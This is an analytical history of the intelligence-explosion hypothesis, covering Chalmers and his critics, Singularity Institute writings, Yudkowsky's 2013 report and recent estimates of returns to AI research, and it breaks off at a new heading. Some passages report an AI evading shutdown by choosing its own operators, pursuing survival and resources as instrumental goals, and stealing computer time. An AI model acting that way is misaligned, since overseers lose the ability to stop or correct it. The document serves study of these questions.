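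The last reason is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in each field.

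In chess and Go, though, this result depends on the scale. Elo points measure players' strength, and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in points, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Hutter's chess example had shown the same problem with scales. The survey also predates much of the recent progress in AI.

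Thorstad also criticizes Chalmers's proportionality thesis and the comparison between Turing and an average person. The example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that large gains would continue through many generations of machines. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability do not always go together. This is also a problem for Good, who made design one of the activities at which his machine excels but never showed that the machines it designed would themselves be better designers.

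Some of Thorstad's case targets a stronger claim than Chalmers made. Thorstad describes hyperbolic growth, which would become infinite in a finite time, as the most common model of an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's argument requires much less growth. At a steady 5% a year, machine intelligence would increase a hundredfold in about 94 years, which roughly fits his timetable. The objections about research productivity and bottlenecks still matter, because even steady growth would require overcoming those obstacles.

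Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author use this difference in *Rebooting the singularity* to distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend but nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also argue that strong growth is plausible, using evidence from machine learning and a new mathematical model. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that AI could improve itself enough, in a short time, to matter for safety.

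One reader objected that Davidson's model treats doubling computing power as equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. Copies of one AI would share the same ideas and blind spots, so running five of them would not be like hiring five people. The co-author asked the reader to imagine copying Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that kept hiring people would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader agreed that a few copies of Ava would be useful roughly in proportion to their number, but thought a whole company of them would be a "groupthink factory".

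## The Singularity Institute's explainers and papers, 2010 to 2012

While academics were deciding which of Chalmers's premises to reject, the Singularity Institute was writing introductions to the intelligence explosion. Its writers had credited the idea to Good since at least 2007, so they did not need Chalmers for that attribution. Starting in 2011, they used his paper's definitions, premises, and replies to people who thought AI was impossible.

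### Two introductions based on Good

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) opens by paraphrasing Good as having expected machines to become "smart enough to make themselves smarter". This is closer to Yudkowsky's self-rewriting program than to Good's machines that design other machines. The paper does not cite Chalmers's, which came out the same year.

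They were more careful than Good about what would happen next. Each improvement makes AIs better at finding further improvements, but the easiest ones come first, so later ones take more work. They thought it was hard to estimate how these effects would balance, but still expected progress to be fast. One reason was that software, rather than hardware, seemed to be holding AI back. Computers keep getting cheaper while programmers search for the right software, so by the time they find it, there may be enough hardware to run many fast copies. For example, if the software arrives ten years after computers become powerful enough to run it, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the money that would once have paid for one copy pays for 32.

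Their approach to control, which the Institute called Friendly AI, was to give the machine good motives before it became powerful. They hoped to prove what a machine would try to do, even if nobody could prove what it would achieve. An inspection of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue might have shown that it searched for winning positions, but could not have shown that it would beat Garry Kasparov. They also argued that a machine with good motives would want to keep them, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. The machine would reject a change to its code that altered its goals, provided it could tell what the change would do.

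That proviso is hard to meet. They imagined a machine making a million changes to its code. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the machine's goals undetected, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%.

In *The Intelligence Explosion*, a January 2011 abstract for what became the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, Salamon and Bostrom credited Good with the term but changed where the process starts and ends. They defined an intelligence explosion as starting with AI comparable to a human and ending with systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole". Good had started later, with a machine already far more intelligent than any human, and had compared it only with individuals. Salamon and Bostrom also thought that self-improvement would take off once an AI was better at designing AI than the whole team of programmers behind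 it, which avoids the weakness in Good's comparison with individuals.

They looked at history to see how much the pace of change can vary. By their figures, early humans took about a million years to expand their productive capacity enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC the same increase took two centuries, and the modern economy adds as much every ninety minutes. They concluded only that slow innovation today does not guarantee that machines would innovate slowly too, and did not treat the figures as a forecast.

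At the 2009 Summit, Salamon had already given most of their reasons for expecting a fast transition, such as the ease of copying and editing software. They thought that relatively few scenarios lacked a fairly rapid takeoff, but did not explain how they had judged this. They also left out diminishing returns, which Salamon and her other co-authors had raised the year before. They cited Good for the intelligence explosion, and Chalmers only for the prospect of human-level AI and its dangers.

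### Muehlhauser's book draft

Luke Muehlhauser, who was executive director from 2011 to 2015 according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, relied on Chalmers much more heavily. Muehlhauser's *BOOK DRAFT: 'Ethics and Superintelligence'* (2011) was part of a planned philosophy book that he posted online for criticism. He used the clipped version of Good's passage, as Chalmers had, and probably took it from Chalmers's paper, though other clipped copies had circulated for years. He then copied out Chalmers's definitions of AI, AI+ and AI++ and the four-line argument, crediting Chalmers for both.

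Chalmers had written that the intelligence explosion "is now often known as the 'singularity'". Muehlhauser tied the word more firmly to Good by promising always to use it for "Good's predicted intelligence explosion". He credited the name to Vinge, who had used it for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence rather than for Good's mechanism.

Muehlhauser also wrote that Chalmers had "formalized Good's argument", which is only partly right, since Chalmers had added the first two premises himself. Anyone who knew Good only from this draft would think his argument included a prediction of when people would build AI.

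Chalmers had stated his time limits loosely, in centuries and decades. Muehlhauser allowed 150 years for AI, 20 years for each of the next two steps and 200 years for the whole sequence. The three periods add up to 190 years, which fits within the total. He called his figures similar to Chalmers's but more precise, though they are also harder to defend. If each machine improves on the last by 10%, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations, which would have to average about five months each to fit within 20 years. One reader asked where the figures came from and whether they were just "long enough to sound conservative".

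In the draft, Muehlhauser also narrowed Chalmers's idea of a defeater. He copied the definition, which covers machines as well as people, but gave examples only about people. He thought human curiosity and the power AI would bring made a lasting lack of interest unlikely. He named the philosopher Thomas Metzinger as an advocate of active prevention. Metzinger argued that the first AIs would be badly designed and might suffer terribly, and Muehlhauser added that they might be unable to tell anyone. Muehlhauser doubted that people would stop building AI, since they had kept building nuclear weapons after seeing what the weapons could do.

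That leaves out the possibility that a machine might decide not to build its successor, which had worried Chalmers and which Good had come across in a science fiction story. Muehlhauser planned to return to defeaters later in the book, so he may have meant to address it there.

### The FAQ and its website

Muehlhauser's *FAI FAQ draft* (2011) answered the question "What is the Singularity?" for a planned list of questions about Friendly AI. He turned Yudkowsky's three schools into three meanings of the word. He explained an intelligence explosion by describing a machine that surpasses people at designing AI, uses that skill to make itself more intelligent, becomes more skilled still, and so on. He cited Good's 1965 paper at the end of this description. Good's 1959 lecture would have been a better citation, because the ultraintelligent machine in the 1965 paper has to surpass people at everything,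 whereas Muehlhauser's has to surpass them only at designing AI.

Readers raised several objections to the draft. One asked how anyone knew that making a mind more intelligent does not become exponentially harder. If it did, the feedback loop would slow or stop at a low level. This reader thought that the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky had mostly answered the objection but that the FAQ should still address it.

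Another reader objected to comparing machines with people, pointing out that for decades nobody had designed a computer without using other computers. On this view, machines will gradually take over more of the joint work, and there will be no moment when they reach the human level and suddenly take off. The objection also applies to Good, who said his first machine would surpass "any man" but didn't mention the man's tools. It does not rule out an explosion, but it suggests that the early part would look like ordinary automation.

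A third reader checked Muehlhauser's claim that Vinge compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, and could not find the comparison in the 1993 essay Muehlhauser cited. Wikipedia also attributed a black hole analogy to Vinge, but its source was the Institute's own page "What is the Singularity?", which gave no source.

Muehlhauser wrote the *Singularity FAQ* for the Institute's website, and it later became MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. The surviving text, from about 2013, opens with the clipped version of Good's passage, followed by the words "The argument is this" and the same two paragraphs that Muehlhauser had used in the draft. Those paragraphs list successes from a 1956 program that proved mathematical theorems to the victories of Deep Blue at chess and IBM's Watson at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and then describe the machine that improves itself. A newcomer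 would naturally read them as an explanation of the quotation, although Good's paragraph has no list of successes and no machine that rewrites itself. The successes also add little to the argument, since neither Deep Blue nor Watson could design anything.

In response to skeptics, Muehlhauser repeated Chalmers's replies to Dreyfus, Penrose, Searle and Block. He also mentioned hidden obstacles, global catastrophe and a totalitarian world government as reasons an explosion might never occur. He did not include diminishing returns in that answer, although one of his readers had asked for that objection.

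The FAQ is less reliable on numbers. Muehlhauser wrote that an emulated brain running at a million times normal speed could do more thinking in one second than a person does in 31 years. The correct figure is less than twelve days. At that speed, a year's thinking would take about 31 seconds, which may be how the mistake arose.

More importantly, he wrongly reported in his list of forecasts that Chalmers gave a probability of over one half to an intelligence explosion by 2100. In the paper, Chalmers gave that probability to human-level AI, and he allowed decades for each of the two further steps to superintelligence. Chalmers's argument therefore allows for human-level AI in 2090 and an intelligence explosion after 2100.

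A reader of the original version had pointed out a related problem. Muehlhauser defined "singularity" as an intelligence explosion but listed predictions of quite different events under "When will the Singularity happen?" He replied that he had fixed this. The later version has a heading about an intelligence explosion, but the section still includes Kurzweil's forecast of a transformation in human capability by 2045 and a prediction by Justin Rattner of Intel that human and artificial intelligence would merge by 2048.

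Muehlhauser also set up a separate website for the concept. In the post announcing it, *IntelligenceExplosion.com*, he said that he had modeled the site on Bostrom's pages about anthropics, existential risk and the argument that people may live in a computer simulation. This presented the intelligence explosion as a topic that philosophers could study separately from the rest of the literature on the singularity. One reader asked how an intelligence explosion differed from recursive self-improvement, since people sometimes used the terms interchangeably. In Good's paper, a machine that improves itself is only one of two routes to an explosion, which suggests an answer.

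### The 2012 chapter

Muehlhauser replaced Bostrom as Salamon's co-author for the *Singularity Hypotheses* chapter, and in December 2011 he posted part of their draft as *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* (lukeprog, 2011). The draft opens with almost the same definition as the abstract but omits the words crediting the term to Good. His name appears in the next paragraph, in a list of eight earlier discussions from Turing to Chalmers.

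In the draft, Muehlhauser and Salamon looked for outcomes that many different paths could lead to, rather than telling a detailed story about the future or assuming that Moore's Law would continue. They gave the evolution of eyes and the emergence of markets as examples, and believed that an intelligence explosion was another. The comparison clarifies their claim but gives little reason to accept it. Biologists know that many paths lead to eyes because eyes have evolved many times, and there is no such record for intelligence explosions.

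The finished chapter, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", which also contains their answer to McDermott, makes three claims. The first is that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. The second is that if people create it, there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion will lead to vastly superhuman AI. The third is that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. The chapter replaces Chalmers's definite predictions, which hold unless there are defeaters, with probabilities, and combines his two steps from AI to superintelligence into one. Its argument is more modest than the one in the book draft. If "substantial" and "good" each meant 50%, for example, the chance of an explosion from AI built before 2100 would be 25%.

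Their case for the second claim starts with the advantages machines would have over brains. Nerve signals travel at about 75 meters per second at most, and light is about four million times as fast. Neurons also fire so slowly that a brain can perform only about a hundred sequential steps in any quick calculation. An AI could use more hardware than fits in a skull, and people or other machines could copy and edit the AI. Copies could share goals, so they would avoid many of the disagreements that slow human organizations.

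These advantages might let machines improve AI quickly. To explain why machines would do so, Muehlhauser and Salamon turned to convergent instrumental goals, which are useful for almost any final goal. Salamon had already argued at the Summit that greater intelligence is one of these goals. Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro also listed survival, more resources and keeping one's present goals.

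This is a better answer than Good gave to the story of the machine that feared for its job, because it gives the machine a reason to act. But the aims on the list can conflict, since a machine that rewrites itself puts its present goals at risk. The FAQ acknowledges that no existing mathematical theory of decisions could handle an agent that modifies itself. Without such a theory, it was hard to say how a cautious machine would choose between conflicting aims.

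Muehlhauser and Salamon also concede that the "self" in "self-improvement" is something of a misnomer. A machine might edit its own code while it runs or create a separate intelligence, or several AIs might design the next generation together. This corrects the narrower description in the Institute's earlier explainers and restores the idea, from Good's paragraph, of machines designing other machines. The chapter's main sections cite Good without quoting that paragraph.

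The chapter refers readers to Chalmers for the details of the feedback loop and adds only a few points of its own. Chalmers had cited Yudkowsky's classification of the three schools and sent readers to the Institute for a longer treatment of how to control AI. It was reasonable for each side to cite the other on the subject the other had studied more closely, but a newcomer who followed the references might count them as independent support. The chapter still relied on Chalmers's least supported assumption, the proportionality thesis, because the advantages of hardware and copying don't provide the missing evidence for it.

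### Human values and the history of the idea

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) started from the intelligence explosion and asked what goals to give the machine. In their first sentence, they cited Good's papers of 1959, 1965 and 1970 for the idea that an intelligence explosion could produce a hugely powerful self-improving AI. They imagined an unstoppable genie that would enforce whatever moral principles people gave it, exactly and everywhere. A genie told to maximize pleasure might wire everyone's brain for constant pleasure, which few people want. They used findings from psychology and neuroscience to argue that human values are too complicated to write down in a few rules. They recommended starting from theories on which value depends on what people would want under ideal conditions, such as being fully informed.

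The FAQ summarizes a similar proposal that Yudkowsky made in 2004. A first machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and the answer would determine the superintelligence's goals. This is probably the closest the Institute came to Good's docility condition, since people would again rely on a machine to solve the hardest part of the problem. But the designers would have to give the first machine this task before it became powerful, whereas Good did not explain why his machine would help.

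Lukeprog's timeline of March 2012, which dates the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good's 1959 lecture, also includes two of Good's ideas about control. In 1970 Good warned that people could not count on switching off an ultraintelligent machine. It could recommend its own operators, choose older men who were not worried about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He wanted people to pay attention to the machines' motivation instead. He also called for an association to consider the problem, and hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. The Institute, which Yudkowsky and others founded in 2000, was roughly the association he had called for.

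In 1982 Good considered building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems of ethics, since philosophers had made so little progress in 2,500 years. He had put the events in the same order in his 1965 paragraph. The timeline omits the docility condition, but it contains far more about Good's views on control than the FAQ does.

One of those readers, the cryptographer Wei Dai, doubted that the history was worth writing, because it did little to help people decide what to do next. Muehlhauser replied that it could reduce undeserved hero worship and show how often people arrive at such ideas independently. He had also hoped to find a good idea that everyone had forgotten, but he found none.

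### From "singularity" to "intelligence explosion"

In their December 2011 draft, Muehlhauser and Salamon gave the clearest reason for the Institute's change of vocabulary. "Technological singularity" had come to mean accelerating change, a limit on prediction or an intelligence explosion. They wanted to defend only the last, so they needed several paragraphs to explain what they were not arguing. They still used the older word when quoting Chalmers on why the subject mattered. A reader complained that they had not defined it by that point and that "the singularity" made the event sound certain to happen.

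The titles changed one after another. The Computer History Museum's biography *Luke Muehlhauser*, which dates from his time at the Institute, mentions a "Singularity FAQ" and "Facing The Singularity", whose titles now have "Intelligence Explosion" in place of "Singularity". The contents list of *The Singularity Hypothesis* on co-editor Eric Steinhart's website gives Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter as "The Singularity and Machine Ethics". Muehlhauser still used that title in the timeline's references in March 2012, so the Institute must have retitled its own copy later.

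Good's term soon became less precise. In *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser (2013) wrote that machines will surpass human intelligence and ability sometime this century, and called this event the intelligence explosion. In Chalmers's terms, machines that surpass people are AI+, and the explosion comes afterward. Muehlhauser also wrote "will" where he and Salamon had written of a substantial chance, presumably because he was addressing a wider audience.

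The Institute changed its own name as part of a deal with Singularity University, a separate organization that ran courses on new technology. Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit in December 2012, and the Institute agreed to rename itself so that people would not confuse the two organizations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January 2013. By then Salamon had been using "intelligence explosion" in titles for more than three years, so the sale cannot explain the change of vocabulary. One supporter shared the announcement in a post titled *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* and welcomed the new name because the word "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning".

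The announcement does not give that reason. It describes a move toward technical research, now that the Summit had passed to Singularity University and the Institute's training in clear thinking had passed to a sister organization, the Center for Applied Rationality. The following month, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described this as a shift away from "movement-building". Researchers had told the Institute that they could feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", so it chose a very general name that contains neither "singularity" nor "explosion".

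## Yudkowsky's 2013 report: from a certain explosion to a question of returns

On 29 April 2013, three months after announcing its new name, the Institute released a 93-page technical report on how much an improved mind could keep improving itself. MIRI's *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013) presents this question as one of the open problems in the Institute's research program. The report, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), opens with the shortened version of Good's passage, then remarks that many people have since gone on to "question Good's unquestionable".

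Yudkowsky refers readers who think an explosion is impossible in principle to Chalmers and to Muehlhauser and Salamon. His own question is how large the second gain is compared with the first when an AI uses one improvement to make another. He calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment, and he includes investment in more or faster hardware. Good's inference works only if these returns stay high enough.

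Yudkowsky sets aside whether an AI would want to improve itself and whether governments would stop it. He says that people otherwise argue in circles, claiming first that an explosion doesn't matter because regulators would prevent it, and then that regulators don't matter because an explosion is impossible.

### The Chicago reactor

To show what such a return does, Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting uranium atoms. On 2 December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod pulled out in six-inch steps. After each step, the neutron level rose and then leveled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the level would now keep climbing.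 It doubled every two minutes and had risen about 16,000-fold when the team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes.

The reaction had a k of only 1.0006, at which the number of neutrons takes about 1,155 rounds of fission to double. The rounds were slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, when the products of fission break down. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had reached 1.0006 alone, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast. k determines whether the reaction runs away, but the time available to stop it also depends on how long each round takes.

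Yudkowsky warns in a footnote that "No argument by analogy is intended", since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He uses the pile only as a simple process to start from. He adds that Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate that the pile would reach the threshold between its 56th and 57th layers, whereas nobody understood thinking that well. An AI might also work around whatever was holding it back, while uranium bricks do not push the control rod back out.

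### Below, just above and far above one

Yudkowsky's strong claim in 2007 had already included the idea that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement. To see why this threshold matters, suppose the first improvement is worth one unit and each improvement leads to another that is k times as large. The table gives the total gain.

| Improvements so far | k = 0.9 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 |
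|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 50 | 1,164 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 100 | 137,796 |

With k at 0.9, the total never exceeds ten units, however long the process continues. But the values in the three columns are close at first, so someone who saw only the early improvements might not be able to tell which case applied.

Yudkowsky calls the case where k is below one an "intelligence fizzle". The argument for it is that most interesting problems have a vast number of possible solutions, so steady gains take exponentially more computing. If the gain is the base-ten logarithm of the work, a million units of work yield a gain of 6. Adding that gain to the work and repeating the calculation yields a gain of about 6.000003. In this world, engineers might build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that it wasn't worth the money, because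 the easy discoveries were gone and a million such machines achieved little more than one did.

Chess gives this argument some support, as in the survey that Thorstad cites, but better programs can achieve higher ratings with less computing power. IBM's Deep Blue was rated around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion, a difference that implies odds of about 18 to 1 in Rybka's favor. However, human programmers made those improvements, so they don't show how well a chess program could improve itself.

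If k is slightly above one, the result is "intelligence combustion". The world economy is full of clever people who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. On this view, there is no reason to expect AI to be different, and no single AI would matter much beside billions of people. Growth would speed up gradually until the economy was doubling in between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this position to Hanson, his opponent in the 2008 debate, though he notes Hanson had not confirmed it.

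The third case, with a prompt k far above one, is the "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky argues that people have never been able to use the gains from agriculture or science to make their brains bigger, faster or better designed, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve itself in all these ways. It could do so quickly, without waiting for new chip factories, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on existing computers.

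Yudkowsky quotes Chalmers's proportionality thesis as a statement of the key issue, and k puts it in a form that people could in principle measure. Chalmers's machines score 110, 121 and 133, starting from a human score of 100. In percentages, each gain is 10%, so k is 1. In points, the gains are 10, 11 and about 12, so k is 1.1. Like the proportionality thesis, k therefore depends on the scale. It also introduces the question of how long each round takes, which Chalmers's induction leaves out.

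### The evidence from evolution

Yudkowsky favors the third case, and his main evidence is human evolution. By his figures, the early human ancestor *Australopithecus* took 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which took another 1.8 million to evolve into modern humans. If intelligence had become much harder to improve, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. He thinks other species would also have nearly caught up in that case. Chimpanzees, for instance, might have started using a simple language while humans were slowly working out grammar.

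Yudkowsky agrees that natural selection probably favored intelligence much more strongly in the later period, which could make up for the shorter time. But he argues that stronger selection could not have offset a steep fall in returns. In a population of 100,000, a mutation that raises fitness by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading to everyone, and takes about 768 generations to spread. If the advantage were only 0.3%, the chance would be 0.6% and the time nearly 7,700 generations, so evolution would almost have stopped.

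This is a good reply, but it concerns the number of offspring, not intelligence. If people preferred mates who seemed slightly cleverer, tiny gains in intelligence could lead to many more offspring. Evolution could then continue quickly while intelligence became harder to improve. Yudkowsky concedes that this would weaken his evidence to the extent that it happened.

Yudkowsky bases his argument about brain size on energy use. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, but he thinks most of the difference between the species comes from how the brain works rather than its size alone. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If better wiring had reduced the energy needed for thinking, and further thinking had been of little use, evolution would have saved energy by shrinking the brain. The brain grew, so extra brain tissue must have become more worthwhile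 as the wiring improved. In his online summary, Yudkowsky offers this argument as a sample idea for people who already know the debate.

This evidence indicates that larger brains increase intelligence but, as Yudkowsky accepts, shows very little about how much. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, which suggests that the benefit of more brain tissue eventually leveled off.

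A more general objection is that humans may have benefited from advances that can happen only once. Language let people pass on what they learned, and a species can't invent language twice. If most of the gap between people and chimpanzees comes from this, a machine with a better brain might not gain a similar lead over people. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have barely crossed the threshold, because they still can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another. But he also recognizes that going from no shared knowledge to a little may matter more than going from a little to a lot. He thinks records of past growth can hardly settle the question. This leaves the case seriously incomplete, because much of the appeal of the chimpanzee comparison comes from the scale of human achievement.

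Evolution's success may also reflect luck, as Shulman and Bostrom had argued. Yudkowsky explains their result with people who must pick five difficult locks in five hours. The few who succeed will tend to have opened the locks at roughly even intervals, whether a lock usually takes ten hours or a hundred. Some steps toward intelligence could therefore be much harder than they look. But a step that hard should take up a large share of Earth's history, and the few million years since *Australopithecus* are too short to contain one. Luck therefore doesn't undermine his evidence from that period, though it may still explain earlier steps.

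All of this concerns natural selection, and engineers may find different steps hard. Yudkowsky expects engineers to have an easier time overall because they can plan ahead. Evolution hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, since half a wheel is useless. Their ability to plan is a reason to think engineers can reach human intelligence, but it doesn't show that their progress beyond it will follow the same curve.

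#### From steady effort to self-improvement

Even if evolution did get steady returns, an explosion requires one more step. Natural selection worked on brains from outside, whereas a self-improving AI would supply its own effort, and more of it as it became more intelligent. Suppose the AI's intelligence depends on the total effort E that has gone into it, and the AI adds effort at a rate proportional to its intelligence.

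| Intelligence | With steady outside effort | When the AI supplies the effort |
|---|---|---|
| √E | Growth slows | Growth is steady |
| E | Growth is steady | Growth is exponential |
| E² | Growth speeds up | Intelligence would become infinite in a finite time |

Yudkowsky thinks evolution's curve was a straight line or somewhat steeper. But a straight line, in the middle row, leads only to exponential growth, which the world economy already has. An explosion requires either a steeper curve or very short rounds. Yudkowsky expects machines to have short rounds because they are fast and easy to edit, but this argument is separate from the one about fossils.

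He also thinks Good's starting point, a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything, is much higher than necessary. Natural selection produced people even though it cannot write a paper on computer science. An AI could match von Neumann at computer science, work much faster and in many copies, and still be poor at charming people. Yudkowsky guesses that an explosion would begin well below that level. This threshold is closer to the lower one in Good's 1959 lecture.

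### The proposal to formalize the curves

People who argued about the intelligence explosion tended to compare it to different things. Kurzweil compared it to Moore's Law, and Hanson to the beginnings of farming and industry. One online commenter compared it to beliefs in the coming of a new world, all of which had so far been wrong. Yudkowsky thought none of these comparisons could settle the matter, and wanted models of what caused past growth.

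His example comes from the economist Robert Lucas, who pointed out in 1976 that the familiar relation between inflation and unemployment had changed when the US Federal Reserve changed its policy. Similarly, Moore's Law describes what human engineers achieved, and it need not hold for engineers who think a million times as fast. They could fit as much thinking into about 21 hours as a human could into the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing. Hanson worried that new concepts are far too easy to invent, and that nobody can test them on something so unlike past experience. Both points have some force, and under the proposal each side would state what evidence would count against its view.

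The proposal has three steps. First, researchers would turn each person's position into explicit curves that relate investment to results, and say which curves past observations rule out. Next, they would put the rival positions into a common model to show which assumptions lead to which outcomes. The last and most ambitious step is to assign probabilities to a wide range of curves, update them on the historical evidence and calculate what they imply. Yudkowsky expected this to answer only a few yes-or-no questions, not to date the arrival of human-level AI, for instance.

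Yudkowsky still gave an explosion a high probability. He said he would be surprised if a formal model did not predict one, though he admitted that he would probably then look for a mistake in the model. Unlike Good, he named a quantity whose value could prove him wrong. He hoped that economists would take up the problem. He and Hanson included the report in the collected edition of their debate.

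### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Economists and AI researchers have since tried to measure something close to k. They usually start from an equation for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) L^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, L is the amount of research labor, λ is how much extra labor helps, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of computers, and research labor grows in proportion to software quality. Progress then speeds up if r = λ/β is above one and slows down if it is below one, where r is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls these two outcomes "foom" and "fizzle".

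In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli compares a new estimate with earlier ones, including one for computer chess by Erdil and colleagues, two from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), and one from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
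|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the efficiency of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values for r are above one, but only one of the ranges lies entirely above one. Good's "unquestionably" therefore goes beyond the evidence. If r were 0.83, progress would slow down even if machines took over all AI research and kept designing better machines.

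Small differences in r matter a great deal. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months. By then, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. With the chess value of r and the same β, each doubling would take about 13% longer than the last, and nine would take nearly six years.

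The faster case is open to doubt because a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas economists usually assume that researchers duplicate some of one another's work. One possible explanation is that computing power grew along with the research workforce, so gains from larger computers were attributed to researchers. Chan and colleagues say this would make r look too high. They also list errors that would make r look too low, such as leaving out improvements developers make after a model's initial training.

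Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first. Forethought, which published their work, says AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as in the recent past, and possibly more than ten times. It also warns readers not to trust the exact numbers.

#### Better machines or more of them

These estimates mostly treat better software as a larger workforce. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that such a model describes an efficiency explosion, not an intelligence explosion. Good's machines were supposed to be cleverer than their designers, and more efficient copies of the same machine would not be cleverer. Yudkowsky had made a similar objection to Hanson's forecasts, arguing that no number of chimpanzees can replace a human thinker.

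Tadepalli tries to address this by separating two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing, on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks.

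Efficiency, the amount of research that AI can do with the same computing, has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by the logarithm of the second gives the 1.07 in the table, only just above the threshold.

The capability estimate relies on a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this growth rate with the spread of task lengths, removes the part due to larger computers, and gets a return of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate assumes that METR's 96 tasks represent AI research well. They may not, because real projects can also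 depend on choosing a good question.

Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The simulations only sample from the range of published evidence, so this figure is not the probability of an explosion. A more useful result is that efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

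#### Computers and time

Even an r above one would not be enough for an explosion if research needs more computing power as well as more researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, get opposite answers from two models. In the first, research labor can largely replace computing power. The second accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI systems, and in it labor can hardly replace computing power at all, so a million artificial researchers would mostly be waiting for results. They plan randomized trials to find out which model is closer to the truth.

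Time may also be a limit, as it was in Chicago. Ord shows that growth can head toward infinity in a finite time only if the time between AI generations shrinks toward zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If each generation took three months and was twice as capable as the last, capability would grow 16-fold a year, which is very fast, but the growth rate would not increase. Developers can shorten the time between generations by improving a model after its initial training, though nobody knows by how much.

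### What AI already contributes

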